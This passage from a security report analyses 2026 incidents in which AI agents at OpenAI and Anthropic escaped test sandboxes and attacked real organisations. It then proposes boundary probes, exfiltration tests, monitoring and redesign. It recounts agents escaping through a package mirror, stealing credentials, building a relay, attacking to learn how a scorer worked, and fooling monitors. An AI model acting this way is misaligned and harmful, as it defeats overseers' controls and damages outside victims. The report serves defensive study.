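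OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders paged by a very severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to send each notification within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the alert on 19 July had counted as very severe, meeting both limits would have stopped the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the entry for the theft of the secrets. However, the rule applies to alerts from software that reads the models' written reasoning, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool.

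Responders also need a quick way to stop everything. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's team shut down six containers that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. A company can't stop every copy of a model without a reliable list of where the copies are running, so it should build that list before an intrusion.

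### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, before it knew which model had attacked it or whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators examined an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had kept stolen material. They found credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already replaced two because they were part of its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility while trying to help.

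Hugging Face had found a matching credential, the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, which together made a coincidence very unlikely. The credential alone might have been a coincidence, because the agents had collected some credentials from public pages where other attackers could find them too. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and accounts, provided Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's address. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests two days before the agents took over its research cluster. An organisation that contacts a breached supplier should therefore ask whether any of its own systems appear in the supplier's evidence, as well as whether its data is safe.

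The early notice was valuable even though it was incomplete. It gave users time to replace their tokens, and it meant OpenAI already knew of a possible victim when it found the credentials. A company that waits for a full account before telling anyone loses both advantages.

### Missed signals and missed decisions

| Period | Signal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, OpenAI | Staff saw messages and forbidden internet access | The later responders didn't know |
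| 27 June, OpenAI | Staff traced an alert to the right test | They let it continue |
| 5–7 July, OpenAI | Staff found a complete takeover of Artifactory | They restarted with a route still open |
| 8–18 July, OpenAI | No alert started an investigation | Detection |
| 11–13 July, Hugging Face | Several tools produced weak signals | Nobody combined them or raised their severity in time |
| 19 July, OpenAI | A tool reported unusual requests | Containment took five and a half hours |

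OpenAI's detection failed between 8 and 18 July. The agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that exposed them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident.

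Better detection wouldn't have solved the other problems at OpenAI. On 27 June, staff had an accurate alert and a correct explanation within the same investigation, but the test continued. A second tool reporting the same behaviour might have led to the same advice. OpenAI needed a rule about when to stop the test and someone with the authority to apply it, and for the July restart it also needed a shared record of what different teams had already seen.

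In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, considers the incident a serious failure of operational security that shows little about AI capabilities. In his view, isolating the agents and then giving all of them access to one connected service was bad design. Browser makers, by contrast, have long assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail, and they limit the damage in advance.

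He is right about the design, and the over-privileged account at Hugging Face was just as ordinary. But the agents' speed and numbers gave the defenders less time. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Human intruders could have used the same flaws, but only a large team could have tried so many paths in one weekend. A company that takes a day to assess an alert may still stop a lone human intruder, but it would have been too late on 11 July.

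### Where the accounts differ

The companies agree on the main sequence of events, but their accounts differ on several points.

The accounts differ first on the agents' motive. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up their message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might reject answers obtained by cheating. METR had access to the agents' reasoning, so its explanation is better supported. The motive matters to a defender deciding where to put decoys, because an intruder looking for answers would open datasets, while one studying a scorer would also look for source code.

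The second question is whether the agents changed Hugging Face's code. OpenAI reports that they modified a private code repository, proposed a change and triggered an automated build. It says the proposal was then closed and its branch deleted, and that the change did not reach a product. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access, but its review found no unauthorised changes or branches. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers examined only what remained after the deletion. Investigators should check the repository's activity log as well as its current contents.

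Hugging Face's and OpenAI's descriptions of the losses also differ less than they seem to. Hugging Face counted five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. OpenAI's longer list includes four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and many internal credentials, which aren't customer content. Someone who read only Hugging Face's description could easily underestimate the intrusion.

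Outside reviewers have examined the attack more thoroughly than the response to it. METR's investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs, mostly from 7 to 13 July, but the scope of their review excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the account of who knew what on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July still comes mainly from OpenAI.

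## Testing whether the boundary holds

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July believing it had closed the way out of its sandboxes, but just after midnight an agent reached the internet again. A company can check such beliefs by regularly attacking its own boundaries in ways that give a clear pass or fail.

### From a claim to a repeatable test

Nobody can test the claim "our sandboxes are isolated", because it leaves out what they are isolated from. The company has to rewrite it as a security invariant, a statement that must always hold, and then choose a probe, an action that can succeed only if the statement is false. The drug-discovery company could start with three:

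| Invariant | Probe | When to run it | If the probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test sandbox can reach the internet, directly or through another system | From a new sandbox, try to contact an outside server that the company runs, by direct connection, by name lookup and through the package mirror | Before every batch of tests and after every rule change | Pause all sandboxes, close the route and search the logs back to the last pass |
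| No more than 100 kbit/s can leave the zone that holds the weights | Send random data from several machines at once and measure what arrives outside | Monthly, and after any change to the boundary equipment | Close the outbound route, even if customers lose service, and check the volume records |
| No single person's account can read the weights | Log in to a test account with a researcher's permissions and try to open a dummy checkpoint without a second approval | Daily, and after any change to permissions | Suspend staff access to the weight store and review every read since the last pass |

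Each probe needs a control. If the outside server is down, every sandbox will look sealed, so the company should run the same probe from a machine that is allowed to connect and confirm that it gets through. It should also check that the logs recorded each blocked attempt, so that the same probes test the monitoring.

The interval between tests limits how long an opening can go unnoticed. With a monthly test, an opening that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. That may be acceptable for a hardware cap that rarely changes, but a model in an open sandbox can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. The company should also decide what goes in the last column in advance, so that staff don't have to argue for a pause in the middle of the night.

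### Trying to take data out

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests, which are staged thefts of data, at an interval it chooses. NIST doesn't include this control in its standard set for high-impact systems, so a company that adopts that set has to add it separately.

The drug-discovery company could put a file of random data next to the weights and try to send it to an outside server. It should never use the real weights, because they would leak if the transfer succeeded. With a cap of 100 kbit/s, at most 7.5 megabytes can arrive in ten minutes. If 40 megabytes arrive in that time, the cap is broken or there is a way around it. The company should try several routes, including the cloud provider's own copying service and made-up domain names, and note how long an analyst takes to react.

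Passing a test shows that the routes tried were closed that day. It provides no evidence about routes nobody thought of, and attempting a bulk transfer doesn't test whether the company would catch data hidden in answers sent to customers. To test for that, the company could alter some words in a sample of answers and see whether its output check flags them.

### Red teams, AI models and auditors

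A red team is a group that a company asks to attack it as a real intruder would. Its main advantage over a scripted probe is that it can find routes nobody has listed. If a red team reaches the weights, it proves that the boundary can be breached, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the boundary holds. Three people working for three weeks put in nine person-weeks, whereas a group in RAND's OC3 class, with ten people and three months, has about 130. Red teams also follow rules that real attackers can ignore, such as a ban on threatening people's families.

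AI models can repeat such attacks far more often. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It also asks outside partners to do this before they test a pre-release model with reduced safeguards. The model studies the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because a successful attempt is a real escape, people supervise the model closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one.

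If the model fails to escape, the company learns only that this model found no way out with that prompt and that amount of computing time. Behaviour also varies between runs. One Claude model that broke into a real company in 2026 stopped once it realised what it had done. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually continued the attack. A company therefore needs to run the test many times and repeat it with each more capable model.

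Outside auditors can compare a company's claims with its records, and they have less reason than its staff to overlook a problem. But they examine only what they have agreed with the company to cover, and only up to the date of their visit. If somebody changes a firewall rule in April, a March audit will miss it, but a scripted probe could catch the change the same day.

### Anthropic's open test environments

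After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever got out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three intrusions into real organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed that its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth intrusion.

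All four incidents happened in environments built by one evaluation partner, Irregular. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, and Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

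| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine with a password it found in a file | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | The model recognised that the company was real but didn't stop for that reason |
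| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company | The public package library removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model realised that the target was real and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 case, from January 2026, began when the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic now wants partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere.

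### The missing connection test

The container in the environment where Opus 4.7 ran had direct internet access. As a simple test beforehand, a script could have tried to contact an outside server, and it would have received a reply within seconds.

The test might have missed the other openings if it had run only in the container where the model started. According to Anthropic's July report, the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed during the exercises, and Opus 4.6 found its way out by exploring. The script therefore has to run on every machine in the exercise, including the targets. Several months later, the internal research model used the same way out as Opus 4.6, so a thorough test in January could have prevented both intrusions.

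Machine time was no obstacle to testing before every run. The runs that led to intrusions lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and a ten-second test before each of the 141,006 runs would have taken about 390 hours in total. But a test of direct connections alone would have passed at OpenAI, where the route out went through the package mirror, so the drug-discovery company's probe tries the mirror as well.

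Irregular built the environments, so it could have run the test most easily. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards and told them they were offline, so it should have demanded proof that they were. Its July report lists checks of all internet access paths among the measures that could have helped, and assigns such measures to both companies. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

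That is a good rule for any company that supplies a model, because the supplier knows best what the model can do. When two companies share a duty, each can easily assume the other has done it. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to permit no outside connection except to the model. It could enforce this by issuing a working access key only after it receives a passing result.

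### Searching the transcripts afterwards

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 working years.

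This is good evidence that such intrusions were rare, but it isn't conclusive. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The reviewing model can also miss attacks. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have overlooked the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The four also don't include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions.

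Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The three intrusions it found first occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of including any of those six, and Anthropic would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. A connection test is much more efficient because a misconfigured environment has the opening in every run, whether or not a model uses it.

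Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what the models believed, because the models had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real. The open connection was a fault under either interpretation, but the revision is a reason to want an outside account. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

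### What general standards miss

Auditors usually check a company against a published standard. FAI examined the most widely used ones, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's catalogue, and concluded that they were not designed for AI training, though it still considers many of their controls essential.

Some gaps in the standards limit what an audit can prove. The standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, so a company could pass an audit without anyone asking who can copy a checkpoint. They also lack common terms for events such as checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to compare incidents between companies. Outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against the signals that equipment gives off.

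Until there is a standard for AI data centres, FAI recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly adds to and changes the NIST catalogue. FAI's analysis covers only data centres that train frontier models and have a single owner and tenant. It doesn't cover a partner's test environment, where all four Claude intrusions began, so a company has to write its own requirements for that kind of environment.

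### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the text.

A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the relevant part for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. A company that signs must name the attackers it defends against. These must include insiders, and the code counts AI models as insiders. They must also include outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which almost exactly matches the outside attackers in RAND's OC3.

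The code's security measures include a register of every copy of unreleased weights, sandboxes around models, and intrusion detection on all networks. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The testing requirements are looser. The code calls for "frequent" red-teaming without giving an interval, and for regular outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

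These security measures are mostly meant to prevent theft of the model. In Anthropic's incidents the weights never left, and the models were in a test environment that was supposed to be closed. An auditor who checked only that a sandbox existed could have approved that environment. Article 55 would be easier to enforce if companies had to show the result of a recent attempt to get out of the sandbox.

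### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself an offence.

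Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine providers that ignore such a request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the market, though. A shortage of specialists may limit the office more than its legal powers do. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 companies.

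The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have moved slowly. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

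As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

### Whether testing is exempt

The companies may have a defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The European Commission also says this publicly. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them.

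The exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, and a model that attacks a real company is arguably in the real world, even if nobody intended it to be. The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and Recital 115 calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle, "if appropriate". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its controlled environment.

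These arguments are probably strongest for a model that the company later released, such as Opus 4.7, and weakest for a research model that never went on sale. The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. Keeping dated test results for its research sandboxes will help a company however the question is settled, because it can show what it checked.

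### How much to publish

Outsiders can't judge a defence they know nothing about, but some details would help an attacker. Knowing that a hardware cap is set at 100 kbit/s doesn't let a thief send data any faster, but a thief who knows that an alarm goes off at 300 megabytes a day can avoid it by sending only 290.

| Detail | Use to outsiders | Use to an attacker | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
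| Invariants and how often the company tests them | Shows what it is really claiming | Little | Everyone |
| Past failures and repair times | Shows whether the tests find anything | Little after the repair | Everyone, after the repair |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Lets them calculate how long a theft would take | Some help with planning | Everyone, if the cap is low enough |
| Alarm thresholds and decoys | Shows how sensitive the monitoring is | Shows how to avoid notice | Outside reviewers and regulators |
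| Unrepaired flaws | Little | A great deal | Those who need to repair or contain them |

The EU's code similarly has companies give the AI Office their full reports, except for redactions that national security law requires, and publish summaries that leave out details that would weaken their security. The code also lets outside reviewers control the publication of their own findings, though companies may hold them to confidentiality agreements.

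Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that others can study it. In July it held back the other transcripts to protect the victims, which is a good reason for delay. The redacted caveats in its August risk report are harder to defend. Anthropic could have named the six security measures involved and let an outside reviewer describe how serious the caveats were.

Companies also have to decide which incidents to report. In September, outside researchers found about 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing, and that it was working on one. The drug-discovery company could adopt a rule now that if a boundary failure lets an intruder or a model reach someone else's systems, it will tell the victim immediately and publish an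 account within a fixed number of days.

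## Changing the architecture as threats and models change

A test result describes the network as it was when the test ran, and an AI company may change something within hours. The company therefore needs a way to keep changing its defences without opening new gaps.

### Why the defences can't stay as they are

The systems behind a boundary change every day, and the changes interact. According to OpenAI, accidental gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who alters a system without realising that it matters to security. Suppose the drug-discovery company connects its log server to an outside paging service to alert analysts at the weekend. The sandboxes already have permission to send logs to that server, so the new connection completes a path from the sandboxes to the internet. Both permissions are sensible, and a reviewer who sees only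 the new one will probably approve it.

Researchers also keep needing connections that nobody planned for. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a training task that depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach. The agent left a note in the package mirror asking others to upload the file, and that note became the first post on what grew into the agents' message board. People and models still need a connection after it is refused, and they may look for a way around the refusal.

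Stronger models are also more valuable to a thief. In early April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring couldn't handle, and new infrastructure was appearing too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

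### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Several firms measure how quickly attackers exploit software flaws, but they count different things. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives figures from another firm, Rapid7, which used CISA's more selective list. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates.

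| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 | Help Net Security |
| Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days in 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 | Garrity |
| Share that attackers exploited by the day of publication | 28.9 percent in 2025 | 23.4 percent in early 2026 | Garrity |
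| Flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in the 2025 comparison | About 200 in early 2026 | Garrity |

The medians of 5 and 80 days differ mainly because VulnCheck's list includes many flaws that CISA's leaves out, and attackers began exploiting some of them only months or years after publication. A few long-running secret attacks can pull the average below zero, so the negative average doesn't mean that attackers usually have a week's head start. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is minus seven days.

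Most of these measures show attackers getting faster, but the number of flaws they exploit within a month has hardly changed. AI's role is less clear. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders don't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in attacks through software flaws. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, about the same rate as for other flaws, and he considers the danger overhyped.

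But his data end in June and cover only disclosed flaws, so they reveal little about the flaws that attackers find and keep secret. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents were using several previously unknown flaws in its package mirror. On 19 July, agents also noticed a recently published flaw in their machine's operating-system kernel. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and took over the machine. Although the 2025 statistics mostly describe people who couldn't do this, an AI company should plan for attackers who can do it routinely.

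Defenders are slower, taking a median of 43 days in 2025 to fully fix a known exploited flaw, according to Paubox. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones. The order uses four criteria: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and whether the affected system is publicly exposed. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

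Even a three-day deadline is too late for the roughly one-quarter of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of publication. For those flaws, a company has to limit what an intruder can reach from the vulnerable system and be able to disconnect or replace that system before a patch exists.

### Keeping the rules as code

A company that expects frequent changes should keep its network rules in text files and let software apply them. A colleague can then review each proposed change as a few added or deleted lines, and a program can test it. The files also record who changed what and why, and the company can restore an earlier version if something breaks. In October 2024 Anthropic announced a plan to define all new production infrastructure this way and have its security team review changes. By August 2026 it was also using automated review before changes took effect.

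The files are useful only if they match the network. An engineer who fixes an urgent problem by hand in the cloud provider's control panel creates a connection that no reviewer sees. The company should therefore compare the live settings with the files every few minutes, and undo any difference or alert somebody.

The software that applies the rules is an attractive target, because whoever controls it can open every boundary at once. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for the system that builds and releases software for its sandbox platform. The drug-discovery company should keep such a system in the management zone and require a second person to sign each change to a boundary, so that a stolen token alone can't open one.

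### One connection from request to removal

Suppose the drug-discovery company is training a model on tasks that need records from a public protein database. A researcher asks for a rule that lets the sandboxes contact the database's website for six weeks.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher adds the rule to the file, with its purpose, an owner and an end date |
| 1 | The path search rejects it, because the sandboxes would be able to reach the internet |
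| 2 | A security engineer proposes that the download server fetch the whole database every week and push a copy to a new data server beside the sandboxes |
| 3 | The new version passes the path search, and a second person approves it |
| 4 | Software applies the rules to 20 of the 2,000 sandboxes, then to 200, then to all |
| 39 | The owner gets a reminder that the rules will expire in a week |
| 46 | Software deletes the rules and the data server, and a probe confirms that the connection is closed |

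The revised version needs three rules instead of one, but the data server never opens a connection itself, so the sandboxes can't use it as a route out. The researcher has to accept records up to a week old and can't use the website's search page. If the task needed live searches, the company would have to build a service that accepts only a protein's identification number, and then judge whether a model could misuse it.

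The first 20 sandboxes should run only probes and no models. A gradual rollout limits the damage from an ordinary fault, since a mistake that stops jobs affects 1 percent of them. It protects much less against a rule that lets a model out, because a model can escape through a single open sandbox.

If a rule that allows a new connection causes failures, the software can safely remove the rule. It also has to end any connections already open under that rule, because many firewalls check a rule only when a connection begins. But if a rule that closes a known hole causes failures, the software should page someone instead of rolling back, because restoring the old version would reopen the hole.

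The end date prevents the company from accumulating forgotten permissions. If it approves three exceptions a week and removes none, it has 312 after two years. If each lasts six weeks and owners renew a fifth of them each time, the number settles at about 23, few enough for one person to review in an afternoon. Each renewal should require a new reason, since otherwise owners will renew every six weeks without thinking.

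### OpenAI's redesign after July 2026

The repair of 5 and 6 July blocked the specific paths agents had used to become administrators of the package mirror, Artifactory. OpenAI later found that by 9 July agents had obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, through a different path behind the service's web interface. Their later attempts to become administrators that way failed, so the repair had partly worked, but agents could still reach a similar function.

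On 20 July OpenAI took the opposite approach and closed almost everything. It denied all outbound network access to the sandboxes in its research container service and required them to run in microVMs. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the service. It then started letting workloads back one type at a time, with conditions on their network access, prompts and monitoring. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests weren't cleared automatically. This is slower than blocking known attacks, but anything the company has forgotten about stays closed.

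The permanent design, which OpenAI described in August, limits outbound access to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks. Other research jobs need case-by-case approval to use that service, including to fetch live pages.

Live fetching can carry messages out of the sandbox, unlike a store of pages collected in advance. This is true even if the sandbox may only read, because the outside server sees the address the sandbox requests, and that address can contain data. On 26 May, agents used an earlier cache to write to websites as well as read them. They found six Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally exposed, created a repository, and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service that ran a Google search on their behalf.

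High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another in the cluster around it. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still work. But both layers have to allow whatever traffic the job legitimately needs, so a second layer wouldn't have stopped the July escape through the package mirror. OpenAI's plan to isolate, restrict or replace shared services is therefore probably the most important part of the redesign.

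A company can replace a service quickly only if its jobs don't depend on that service's peculiarities. If sandboxes request packages from a neutral internal address in a standard format, the company can put different software behind that address overnight. If hundreds of training scripts use one product's special features, engineers will argue for keeping that product even after a break-in. Some companies also run two different products at once. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, such diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

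OpenAI also put independent firewalls and gateways around its clusters, with controls that prevent workloads from changing their own boundaries or creating new ways out. This addresses the weakness agents exploited on 19 July, when they used stolen cloud credentials to open new entry points from the internet.

OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, and software that automatically ends a test if the people it pages don't respond soon. If a job saves its progress every 30 minutes, an unnecessary stop wastes 15 minutes of computing on average, plus the time to restart. Saving more often reduces that waste, which makes it easier for responders to stop a job when they aren't sure they need to.

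Some of this work was unfinished in August, and the results so far come from OpenAI itself. The design addresses the routes that agents used in July. That is necessary, but it doesn't show how well the design would withstand new routes.

### Anthropic's changes in the same year

Anthropic started earlier, in April 2026, when its security team began a company-wide hardening effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

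The resulting measures resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations and shared services. It also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customers' data. Anthropic identified these measures before the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that a company can work out what to fix without suffering such an incident.

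But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran, and its models reached real companies' systems during those evaluations. A hardening programme protects only the systems on its list, so the drug-discovery company should first list every place where its models run, including other firms' computers, and then decide which ones to leave for later.

In August Anthropic added software that monitors its internal tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some of these environments still needed manual review at the end of the month.

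Anthropic had to modify the monitoring software for use in training. A model in training repeats whatever earns a high score, so if the monitor lowers the score each time it catches an escape attempt, the model may learn to make attempts that the monitor misses. A firewall that blocks every attempt in the same way doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to put fixed limits in place first and treat monitoring the model's behaviour as an addition.

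### Upgrades that depend on what a model can do

A company can also decide in advance that a more capable model will require stronger defences. Anthropic's scaling policy was an early example. Under the 2024 version, if tests showed that a model had passed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade its security or its safeguards against misuse. The company has revised the policy often, as Anthropic's list of versions shows:

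| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the interval between capability tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two, and promised to review thresholds at each security upgrade |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop |
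| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, adding public roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more clearly |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Revision is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 could have written good thresholds for the models of 2026. But a company can also revise a requirement it is about to miss. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic publishes comparisons between most successive versions, so outsiders can at least see what changed. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic promises not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them, although Anthropic itself judges whether that was the reason.

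Tests also have to give enough warning. Suppose a model passes a threshold the day after a test, the next test is six months later, and the stronger defences take another six months to activate. The model would go without those defences for a year. A company can avoid this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, but it then has to predict how quickly the model's abilities will grow. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for such a safety margin, but in 2024 the company conceded that its methods couldn't predict these margins with confidence.

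Measuring models' abilities has also become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't passed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out increasingly required subjective judgement. By August, according to ai.rud.is, models had reached the top of the best task-based tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer measure differences between the strongest models.

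The same review points out that the policy has no threshold for offensive hacking, even though hacking ability caused more of the changes in Anthropic's August report than anything else. The April hardening effort also began with the security team's own assessment of growing risks. A company should therefore add triggers that don't depend on a capability score. It could review its architecture whenever the number of agents doubles, a model gets a new kind of tool, or another laboratory reports an escape.

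### Planning for buildings and chips

A laboratory can change software rules in an afternoon but not a shielded building, so the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on the requirements that a laboratory has to plan years ahead. To be able to activate SL5 within six months of a decision, it must already have finished all the work that takes longer than that.

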